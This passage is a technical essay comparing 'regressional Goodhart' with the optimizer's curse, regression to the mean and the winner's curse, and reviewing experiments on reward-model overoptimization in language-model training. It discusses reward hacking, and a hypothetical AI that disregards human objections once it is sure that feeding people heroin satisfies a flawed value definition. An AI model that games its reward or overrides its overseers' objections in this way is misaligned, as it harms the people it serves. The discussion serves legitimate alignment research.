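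$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than i*. The right-hand side averages zero, since j's estimate is unbiased and the noise does not affect which option is j. So the left-hand side, the overestimate, averages at least zero, and more than zero unless the best option always gets the highest estimate.

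The proof doesn't require the noise to be normal, independent or equally large for every option. It covers Yudkowsky's ten actions, for example, where some estimates were 50 times noisier than others.

Unbiased estimates can be predictably wrong. In the hiring example, the test is unbiased, so applicants with an ability of 1.77 score 1.77 on average. But applicants who score 3.55 have an average ability of only 1.77. The first average is for applicants with the same ability and the second is for applicants with the same score. Galton's averages also came from different groups when he went from parents to children and then from children to parents.

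In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is the true value plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is 0.85 standard deviations. It is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. An auction among three oil companies gives the same 0.85, because the highest estimate wins and the estimates differ only by noise.

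Smith and Winkler call equal options, in a sense, the worst possible case. The overestimate is largest there, but the shortfall is zero, because all three options were worth the same and the decision-maker couldn't have done better by choosing another.

They then spaced the true values evenly, but a simulation error made the published figures for this case wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. With gaps of one standard deviation between the three options, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. With gaps of two, the decision-maker picks the best option 92 percent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, about four times the original figure. The curse therefore fades much more slowly as the gaps widen than the 2006 paper reported.

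The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by $10. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the higher estimate is $5 too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. This could happen with two plans for developing the same oil field, if both rely on one estimate of its oil. Hu and Tang also account for shared errors in their model, because an error that affects every candidate equally can't change which one is chosen.

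In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) describes a paper he published in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, whose results overlap heavily with Smith and Winkler's but were reached independently. The 2007 paper, which other authors have cited only three times, analyzes a decision tree with many branches and a choice between two options in each. Averaging over the branches reduces ordinary random error but not the error that comes from choosing, because every choice favors an option that looks good. Gelman considers the two papers special cases of one principle and writes that the winner's curse has a similar mathematical structure.

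### The translations side by side

| Field | Proxy | Goal | Term for r | Result in the field's terms | In the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Mid-parent's deviation in height | The part parents pass on | Ratio of regression, 2/3 | Children deviate 2/3 as much as mid-parents | Expected goal for a given proxy |
| Test theory | Observed score X | True score T | Reliability ρ | $\hat{T} = \rho X + (1-\rho)\bar{X}$ | Expected goal for a given proxy |
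| Animal breeding | Measured trait | What the animal passes on | Heritability h² | R = h²S | Average goal of a selected group |
| Oil auctions | A company's estimate | Value of the tract | None; r = 0 within one auction | The highest bidder has usually overvalued the tract | Overestimate of κ times the noise's standard deviation |
| Capital budgeting | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | None | Forecasts for accepted projects look too high | Overestimate among options above a hurdle |
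| Decision analysis | Estimate $V_i$ | True value $\mu_i$ | None needed | $\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*} - V_{i^*}] \le 0$ | Overestimate averages zero or more |

Researchers on heredity, testing and breeding asked how much of a high score's lead over the average is real, while those who studied auctions, budgets and decisions asked how much of it is error. In the normal model, these two amounts always add up to the whole lead.

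### Where the older effects differ

The older terms aren't interchangeable, though. Regression to the mean can occur without anyone choosing anything. The mid-parents of Galton's tall children were closer to average than the children were, even though nobody had selected the mid-parents. Smith and Winkler's theorem applies to any fixed set of options, even if they don't come from a population with a mean to regress to.

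The winner's curse involves rivals, which changes what a sensible person should do. A company that hires by test score sees every applicant's score. A bidder sees only its own estimate, although its rivals' estimates would be very useful because they are about the same tract. So the bidder has to consider what it would learn from winning. With three bidders, normal errors and no other information, a company that wins should value the tract at 0.85 standard deviations less than its own estimate. To make a profit, it has to bid even less than that.

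If every bidder does this, the highest estimate still wins, but the winner isn't disappointed on average. Thaler therefore says the curse can't occur when all bidders are rational. Bidding correctly is difficult because extra rivals are a reason to bid more to win the auction, but also a reason to bid less to avoid the curse. Thaler describes experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which people in larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have become more cautious. They lost an average of 88 cents per auction, where the theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

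Economists also use "winner's curse" for situations with no measurement error. In a problem by Samuelson and Bazerman, which Thaler also describes, a company's shares are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 under its present owners, and would be worth 50 percent more to a buyer. The owners know the value, the buyer doesn't, and the owners accept any offer that is at least as high as the value. If the buyer offers $60, the owners accept only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them. Those shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average. Every possible offer loses money on average, yet more than 90 percent of the people who tried the problem made one. The buyer loses because the owners know the value, so in Garrabrant's taxonomy this looks more like adversarial Goodhart than regressional.

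### What is left for the new term

These differences don't make regressional Goodhart new, because Manheim and Garrabrant's model has one chooser and no rivals. The model adds noise to the goal. If that noise averages zero at every value of the goal, every estimate is unbiased given the true values, and Smith and Winkler's theorem predicts the overestimate, whether or not the noise is normal. If the noise and the goal are both normal, the breeders' formulas give the size of both the overestimate and the shortfall. Regressional Goodhart therefore adds nothing to these older results in the mathematics of the normal model.

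One commenter in the forum discussions resisted equating "the tails coming apart" with regression to the mean. The commenter thought the interesting part was that the most extreme cases on one measure aren't the most extreme on another. That distinction is fair, but it is the same as the distinction between the overestimate and the shortfall, and breeders already measure the shortfall with the accuracy of selection.

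The theorem doesn't apply to the other categories in the taxonomy, because it assumes an unbiased proxy. In Garrabrant's example, a proxy runs from 0 to 1000, and the goal equals the proxy except at 1000, where the goal is 0. If every proxy value is equally likely, options with a goal of 0 have an average proxy value of 500, so the proxy is badly biased for them. The argument that alignment renamed an old effect therefore applies only to regressional Goodhart.

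Hu and Tang only partly support the claim that regressional Goodhart is an old effect under a new name. They combine the breeder's equation, regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse in a single proposition, but they use "regressional Goodhart" narrowly, for a special case of the same model rather than as another name for the older effects.

AI researchers could come across the older name in a textbook from their own field, without reading decision analysis journals. The forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage on the curse from the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. That edition came out in 2009, eight years before Garrabrant's taxonomy.

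## The case that the new category is more than a new name

If the mathematics is old, defenders of the new term have to justify it on other grounds. They can argue that it covers more cases than the older names, that it usefully distinguishes this effect from the other three Goodhart categories, that it suits the enormous searches AI systems carry out, or that AI researchers are more likely to notice it.

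### Proxies that aren't estimates

Smith and Winkler's theorem is about estimates, such as a forecast, in dollars, of what something is worth. Many proxies aren't estimates. A basketball coach who picks players by height doesn't think 84 inches means 84 units of ability, so height can't overestimate ability. But the coach still ends up with worse players than someone who could see ability directly.

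Garrabrant allowed for this in the taxonomy post. He compared percentiles. If a proxy is only correlated with the goal, a typical option from the top 1 percent by proxy has a lower goal value than one from the top 1 percent by goal. In the hiring example, with a large pool of applicants, the top 1 percent of scorers have an average ability of 1.88, while the most able 1 percent average 2.67.

So regressional Goodhart, unlike the optimizer's curse, covers the coach's case. But this difference matters less than it seems, because a change of units can turn the coach's proxy into an estimate, as doubling the intelligence scores did in Lewis's example. If height and ability are jointly normal with a positive correlation ρ, and both are measured from their averages, then dividing height by its standard deviation and multiplying by σ/ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of ability, gives ability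 plus independent noise, with a reliability ratio of ρ². Breeders don't need the rescaling, since their accuracy of selection is ρ itself. If ρ is 0.5, the coach gets half the gain that a perfect measure would give.

The wider category also combines two problems that can occur separately. A shortfall occurs alone in the coach's case, as does an overestimate with Smith and Winkler's three worthless options. Someone told that a decision suffers from regressional Goodhart therefore still doesn't know whether to distrust the score, the choice, or both.

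### Noise and bad models

Garrabrant gives different advice for each of the four categories. If noise is the only problem and every score is equally noisy, he advises taking the top-scoring option. For extremal Goodhart, he recommends an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that the option is very different from the cases where people learned to trust the proxy. For causal Goodhart, he suggests choosing among cases that already have a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it. For adversarial Goodhart, he suggests little beyond keeping the proxy secret or making it very simple.

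A remedy for one kind of Goodhart effect can give worse results when applied to another. One remedy for the extremal kind is quantilization, which Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The chooser starts with a trusted distribution of options whose average error is at most c, keeps only the top fraction f by proxy value, and picks one of those at random. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in the options the chooser kept. In the hiring example, a company that picked at random from its ten top scorers would get an average ability of about 1.2, instead of the 1.77 it would get by hiring the top scorer.

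Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, describe a field that has trouble with this distinction. Researchers in this field fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use a model to estimate how much better the policy is. They found 55 such papers in a sample from *Management Science*. Of these, 53 relied on a model's predictions to evaluate the policy, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had chosen it.

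A common defense is to split the data, train a model on each part, and use one model to choose the policy and the other to evaluate it. This works against noise because the two models' random errors are independent. But it fails when both models are wrong in the same way.

In the simplest example, a treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line until the strength reaches 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A researcher with unlimited, noiseless data fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate except at the far end, where it keeps rising while the outcome falls. So the researcher chooses a strength of 1, expects 99.5 percent of the best possible outcome, and gets zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

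This is nearly the same as Garrabrant's example of a proxy that runs from 0 to 1000 and fails only at 1000. In the taxonomy, it would count as extremal Goodhart, specifically model insufficiency, which Manheim and Garrabrant attribute to too few observations or a preference for a simpler measure.

In another of Bastani and colleagues' examples, the error comes from too few observations. Refugees' outcomes depend on one personal trait and not on which of two cities they live in. But almost all past refugees went to city B, so the data barely show whether the trait helps everywhere or only there. The researcher uses regularization, which keeps a model's coefficients small so that it doesn't fit noise, and this splits the trait's effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then recommends sending people with more of the trait to B and everyone else to A, and predicts a gain that doesn't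 exist. A model trained on fresh data has the same error.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement with 33,000 past refugees, 43 locations and employment odds that no placement policy could improve. A standard method still reported gains of around 60 percent, comparable to the 22 to 75 percent in published studies. This is weaker evidence about bad models because the same model chose and evaluated the placements, so ordinary noise also contributed. They think this model's bias was so large because its predictions were unstable. A more stable regression had a smaller bias, but retraining it on resampled data didn't remove that bias, which they attribute to misspecification.

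The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false, either. After the criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) estimated the gains again in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. One of their methods uses only refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, so it doesn't require guessing how anyone would have done elsewhere. The results were consistent with the original 2018 estimates.

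This is the strongest of the four arguments. People who call both problems the winner's curse may think splitting the data solves both. But the argument supports having two names, and one of them could have been the optimizer's curse. Bastani and colleagues drew the distinction without the taxonomy, using the ordinary statistical terms misspecification and regularization.

### Searches too large to list

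Yudkowsky argued that an AI can suffer from the optimizer's curse without having a list of options. It might use gradient ascent, which improves a plan in small steps by following the slope of the estimated value. If the estimate is wrong somewhere, the slope is wrong too, and the AI climbs towards the error. In effect it chooses from an enormous number of plans, most of which it never examines, and a more powerful AI chooses from even more.

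Smith and Winkler, and the oil engineers before them, already knew that the overestimate grows with the number of options. It grows slowly if the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every option. Going from 100 applicants to a million would raise the company's average overestimate from 1.77 to about 3.4, and it would raise the winner's average ability by the same amount.

Yudkowsky's point about the correction is harder to dismiss. Suppose an AI's designers define human values in terms of human brains, and get the definition slightly wrong. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what people want, so it pays attention when they object. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that feeding people heroin satisfies the definition. Their objections then give it no further information about its target. More data would have corrected an error caused by noise, but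 here it makes the problem worse, because the AI's estimates of a faulty definition become more accurate.

*AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, makes a similar point about beliefs. An agent that maximizes its own expectation of the goal is using that expectation as a proxy, because its beliefs only approximate the best ones it could have. If it tries to model the errors in its beliefs, that model can be wrong too. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski withdrew the earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart. He argued that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong proxies is itself a slightly wrong proxy.

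These are good reasons to worry about powerful optimizers. But the errors that matter most here are the ones that remain however much data the AI collects, and the taxonomy usually treats those as extremal. *Embedded Agency* discusses the problem under extremal Goodhart, asking whether a prior can account for the flaws in proposals that an optimizer has designed to score well under that same prior. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) nevertheless equates Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky's most alarming argument, with "regressional Goodharting", the category Garrabrant considered by far the most benign.

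### A familiar name

AI researchers know Goodhart's law. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces reward-model overoptimization as a form of it. Someone who doesn't read decision analysis journals might therefore recognize a problem named after Goodhart.

That argument supports the term "Goodhart" more than the term "regressional". The textbook passage gives only the popular wording of Goodhart's law, about measures and targets. Its practical advice, to check the final system with fresh human judgments and other tests, would be sensible whichever category of Goodhart effect caused the problem.

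*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the taxonomy's names, but it defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that holds in training and then degrades under optimization pressure. In its example, someone asks an AI agent to make code fast. Speed goes along with good engineering at moderate effort, but an agent that pushes hard enough writes fast code that nobody can maintain. This is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. The name "Goodhart" may have encouraged the mix-up, because people know Goodhart's law as a claim about measures that stop working. The measure keeps working in the normal model, and the name "optimizer's curse" doesn't suggest otherwise.

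### What can't be avoided

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided" because any inexact metric necessarily diverges from the goal in the tail. But overestimating the goal value on average can be avoided if the proxy is calibrated, meaning that options with a proxy value of m have an average goal value of m.

One calibrated proxy is the posterior mean, which is the expected goal value given everything the chooser has observed. Call the observations D and the goal value of option i $G_i$, and let

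$$\hat{G}_i = \mathbb{E}[G_i \mid D]$$

The chooser takes the option i* with the highest posterior mean. Anyone who knows D also knows which option that is, so the definition applies to it as it does to any other option:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*} \mid D] = \hat{G}_{i^*}$$

Averaging over all possible observations gives an expected overestimate of exactly zero. *AISC team report* reaches the same result.

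This doesn't contradict Smith and Winkler's theorem, because the posterior mean is biased in their sense. In the hiring example, it is half the score, so applicants with an ability of 2 have posterior means that average 1. Applicants with the same posterior mean still differ in ability, but those differences average out, even among the highest scorers.

The company still hires the same person, so "cannot be avoided" is true of the shortfall, at least until the company finds a better test. The older literature treats the overestimate and the shortfall separately. It uses Bayesian estimates to remove the overestimate and the breeders' accuracy of selection to measure the shortfall.

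The proof assumes that the chooser's prior is right. Demski suggests the weaker requirement that nobody can systematically improve the estimates just by looking at how high they are. A company can work towards this by keeping records. If the people it expected to have an ability of 1.8 turn out to average 1.5, it can lower its future estimates of 1.8. Demski thinks this goes a long way towards solving regressional Goodhart but doesn't solve the extremal kind, because there are few records of scores that almost never occur.

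### Whether anything collapses

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between proxy and goal. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind doesn't fit this definition. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, height is as good a guide among the tallest players as among the rest. The post suggests either dropping the category or widening the definition of Goodhart's law to include it. Its author would rather reserve the law for failures beyond the loss expected from an imperfect correlation. In reply, Manheim mostly pointed to his later work.

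Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider only the options whose proxy value is above some cutoff. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among those options does fall towards zero as the cutoff rises. In the hiring example, the correlation is 0.71 among all applicants and about 0.30 among the top 1 percent.

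But the formula that predicts ability from a score still holds for the top scorers. The correlation falls only because their scores are close together, so the scores can't explain much of the variation in their ability. The expected goal value also keeps rising with the cutoff, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". With some other kinds of noise, more selection can be useless or even harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

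Manheim and Garrabrant also write that the goal is higher on average among cases that score above a high cutoff, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their categories don't match what people originally meant by Goodhart's law and related terms. Their own simple model of regressional Goodhart doesn't meet their definition of a Goodhart effect unless a lower correlation among the top scorers counts as a collapse.

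### Where regressional Goodhart ends

The taxonomy helps people choose a remedy only if they can tell its categories apart. Commenters on Garrabrant's post had trouble placing Lewis's "tails come apart". One would have put it under extremal Goodhart because Lewis's ellipse looked almost exactly like what they had pictured when reading Garrabrant's extremal example.

In that example, the proxy and the goal are normal and correlated, but only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. Someone samples k points and picks the one with the highest proxy value. At first, increasing k raises both the proxy and goal values of the chosen point. But the point on the circle with the highest proxy value has only an average goal value, so as k keeps growing, the chosen point's goal value eventually falls back to the average. Suppose that before points outside the circle were excluded,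 the correlation was 0.7 and both variables had a standard deviation of 1, and that the circle has a radius of 3. The chosen point's expected goal value then peaks at about 1.25, when its proxy value is near 2.1. At a proxy value of 2.9, the expected goal value is only about 0.5.

Garrabrant answered that Lewis's effect belongs under regressional Goodhart, though the two categories can't be separated completely because the regressional kind is always present. Strong selection makes the result worse when the circle is there, whereas without it, choosing the highest proxy value only fails to find the best point.

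This suggests testing whether selecting harder eventually lowers the expected goal value. The test works for clear cases. Another commenter pointed out that a random 7-foot man in his twenties would probably be good at basketball but not good enough for the NBA, which is a regressional case. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk, so his is an extremal case. But a coach can't use the test to predict the height at which expected ability starts to fall.

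Some cases also fit both definitions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example in which a language model can give three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is a weighted average of quality and an irrelevant feature that response 3 has a lot of. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's ordinary output, yet response 3 has the highest reward and the lowest quality. Choosing it meets the definition of regressional Goodhart, because it selects for the difference between proxy and goal. The case also meets the definition of extremal Goodhart, since response 3 is a rare response for which the usual relation between reward and quality fails. It is extremal when judged by the effect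 of selecting harder. With best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single sample to 0.84 for four, then falls to 0.47 for 100, because by then the samples usually include response 3.

Noise alone can produce the same pattern if some options are noisier than others. In one example in *AISC team report*, every estimate is unbiased, but the amount of noise is chosen at random for each option. The expected goal value rises with the score at first, then falls back towards the average, because the highest scores come mostly from the noisiest options. The report presents this as regressional Goodhart. Later, it divides the options into safe ones with little noise and unsafe ones with a lot, and attributes a similar decline to extremal Goodhart. Yudkowsky's ten actions, where the worst options had the noisiest estimates, could also fit either category.

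## How much of reward-model overoptimization comes from noise

Gao and colleagues brought the term regressional Goodhart into language-model training, using it for part of what happens when developers optimize against a reward model. At first the gold reward rises, though by less than the reward model's score. Later it falls while the score keeps rising. Noise easily explains why the gold reward rises less than the score. The fall is harder to explain by noise, and experiments so far haven't shown what percentage of the fall is due to it.

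### Gao and colleagues' experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. To train the proxies, Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score pairs of responses to the same prompt, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as better. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10 percent for testing. Because the labels always matched the gold reward, the proxies' errors came from their limited size, data and training, not from labelling errors.

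They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used either best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they mostly ran without a KL penalty.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

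### Two laws for the gold reward

The laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence with the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

If R is the average gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, the law for best-of-n is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and the law for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

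Each method has its own fitted α and β. Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and then falls faster and faster. Under the reinforcement learning law, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails near there.

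Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to better gold scores. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

### What noise alone would do

Gao and colleagues compared these curves with a prediction for pure noise. Their lemma is the formula from the hiring example, with the reliability ratio r as its slope, plus an error term ε. It assumes that the goal G is normal and the noise Z is independent of it. If the noise is also normal, ε is zero. If the noise instead has any smooth distribution that stays within δ of its mean, ε shrinks faster than the variance of the noise as δ goes to zero.

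To prove the second case, they set both means to zero and approximated the goal's density f near the proxy score c by a straight line. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G+Z=c] \approx c + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\frac{f'(c)}{f(c)}$$

which looks a lot like Tweedie's formula, an older result in statistics. The fraction measures how quickly goal values become more or less common around c. Above the average they become rarer, so a high score is more likely to be a slightly lower goal value with good luck than a slightly higher one with bad luck. For a normal goal the fraction is −c/Var(G), and the result agrees with rc when the noise is small.

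In both cases a higher score means a higher expected goal value, because r is positive. With this kind of noise, the gold reward would keep rising as long as the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward fell in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise breaks the lemma's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

The assumption that bounded noise is small does matter. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, noise of plus or minus 10 is bounded and independent of a normal goal, but a score of 9 almost certainly means a lower goal value than a score of −8. How small does the noise have to be? For a normal goal and independent noise, the slope of the expected goal value at a score of c is

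$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid G+Z=c)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

The expected goal value falls as the score rises only where the variance of the noise given the score is larger than the goal's variance before the score is known. If the noise stays within δ of its mean, its variance given the score is at most δ², so the expected goal value always rises with the score when δ is less than the goal's standard deviation. The conclusion therefore holds for moderate noise as well as for the very small noise in the lemma.

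### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues assigned parts of their laws to the Goodhart categories. The proxy score was roughly linear in d, so they interpreted the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in a proxy's training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the optimized model would write answers so long that the extra length no longer helped.

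We can check the reading of α by working out what the normal model predicts. The most efficient way to raise a normal proxy score for a given divergence is to shift its whole distribution upward. Shifting it by s standard deviations costs a divergence of s²/2, so s = √2·d. The goal gains a fraction √r as many of its own standard deviations, which gives

$$R(d) = \sigma\sqrt{2r}\;d$$

where σ is the goal's standard deviation. This is their law with β = 0 and α = σ√(2r). The proxy's slope is σ√(2/r), and the difference between the two slopes is the overestimate per unit of d. So the reading makes sense if the normal model holds.

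The formula α = σ√(2r) fits the reinforcement learning results badly, though. Gao and colleagues fit the curves well with one value of α for all their proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. If the formula held, the smallest and largest proxies would be equally reliable. That is hard to believe, since the larger ones generally learned faster from extra data and produced better gold scores.

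The split between α and β in that law also depends on the units. Measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of natural-log units multiplies d by 1.20, which turns α into (α + 0.18β)/1.20. The proxy's slope is only divided by 1.20, so α becomes a larger fraction of that slope, and some of what counted as regressional Goodhart now counts as extremal. The best-of-n law doesn't have this problem, because changing the units only rescales each of its coefficients.

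The proxy scores that Gao and colleagues reported are another difficulty. In the normal model, the winning proxy score in best-of-n is 1.28d standard deviations above the mean for n = 2 and 1.35d for n = 60,000, so it rises with d in nearly a straight line that bends very slightly upward. Gao and colleagues found that a straight line fitted poorly because their scores bent slightly downward. The law they had used for the gold reward also fitted poorly, because its predictions were too low at large divergences, where the scores seemed to straighten out. If the proxy's slope changes with d, so does the difference between that slope and α.

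The winning score in best-of-n depends only on how scores vary among the model's ordinary responses, so the downward bend suggests that very high proxy scores were rarer than in a normal distribution. Gold scores can have the same shape. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found a longer tail on the low side every time. With such gold scores, even a perfect reward model would produce a gold curve that bends down, and the fitted β would include some of that bend. So β probably doesn't measure extremal Goodhart alone.

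Noise still doesn't explain the fall in gold reward, since a perfect reward model would never make the gold reward go down. Gao and colleagues also plotted the gold reward directly against the proxy score, which avoids KL divergence. In the normal model that plot is a straight line with slope r, but theirs rose and then fell for both methods. Their argument that the fall needs another cause is therefore much stronger than their division of the curve into α and β.

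They also wrote that causal Goodhart would look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. If a proxy rewards length only because informative answers tend to be long, choosing longer answers raises the score without raising quality. Even if α measured wasted optimization well, we couldn't use it to work out how much of the waste came from noise.

### Iterated training

Developers often collect new comparisons during training and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the effect. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

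$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Going from one round of training to k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward and leaves the α term unchanged. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes from this that iterated training doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart. But the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so it couldn't have shown a change in α. If each round's reward model learned from more data than the last, we would expect it to have less noise.

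Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this kind of training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The gap between the proxy score and the gold reward shrank with each round, though most methods improved little after the third. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the language model from its original state.

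One of their results comes close to separating noise from distribution shift, a change in the kind of response the reward model has to judge. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, including when the reward model learned only from the latest comparisons and so had no more data than in the first round. But those comparisons came from a language model that had already been through optimization. Redrawing the noise wouldn't be expected to prevent the collapse, so unfamiliar responses probably caused most of the fall in the first round.

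Keeping all the comparisons improved results further, mainly at divergences between 50 and 200. This reward model had more data, so less noise is one plausible reason. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setup Wolf and colleagues tried.

They also tried continuing from the previous round's language model instead of restarting. In one version, the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Their rounds were long enough to overoptimize, so this isn't a fair test of the formula, which divides a fixed distance between the rounds. But it does show that a better reward model can't always repair a language model that has already been overoptimized.

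### Accuracy and the reliability ratio

If noise were the only problem, developers could predict the result of optimization from an ordinary accuracy test, which measures the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues guessed that reward models that did equally well on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this.

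Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related idea in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimized against every model with PPO and with best-of-n (n = 1,280).

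For each pair, they divided the improvement in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the improvement from optimizing the gold model itself. In the normal model, this ratio is √r for best-of-n, which breeders call the accuracy of selection.

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should depend on noise. They took two random responses with normal gold scores, added independent normal noise to each, and wrote the chance that the order stays the same as an integral. They considered it too complex to solve and computed it numerically. It does have an exact solution, though, which statisticians have known since the 1890s. If a is the accuracy, then

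$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{r}, \qquad r = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

| Accuracy | Reliability ratio | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

They plotted accuracy against what they call the degree of overoptimization, which is the optimized model's gold reward divided by its proxy reward. They used a lemma from Gao and colleagues to show that this degree equals the reliability ratio in the normal model. The name is confusing because the value is 1 when there is no noise and falls as the proxy gets worse. It also measures only the overestimate, so it can't be used to tell whether the gold reward has started to fall.

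Accuracy predicted the results, but not very precisely. Its rank correlation with the share of the possible improvement achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. In the normal model, accuracy determines that share for best-of-n, so the best-of-n correlation should be close to 1.

Some of the difference might come from how Wen and colleagues measured accuracy. They used a standard test set of responses written by other language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured this way can mislead if the test responses differ a lot from the ones the reward model will score in training. But when Wen and colleagues drew the test responses from the language model they were optimizing, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO.

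It mattered more which responses they compared. The most useful test for best-of-n was whether the proxy could tell middling responses from poor ones, while for PPO it was whether the proxy could tell very good responses from middling ones. They think this is because PPO optimizes harder and so reaches better responses. A single reliability ratio can't describe a reward model whose errors matter more in one range of quality than in another.

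Some pairs also fell well away from the predicted curve. Wen and colleagues suggested that other kinds of Goodhart effect might be responsible, but part of the explanation could be that they normalized the reward scores before calculating the ratio. If this gave the gold and proxy scores the same spread, the ratio in the normal model is √r, while their curve shows r. At 75 percent accuracy, for instance, the curve gives 0.50 and the ratio would be 0.71. Pairs could therefore fall away from the curve even if noise were the only problem.

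The rest of their results provide better evidence. With the model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased, which is what noise alone would produce. With the model trained on 15 percent flipped labels as gold, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Some of the proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracies, and the normal model can't explain a fall whatever the accuracy.

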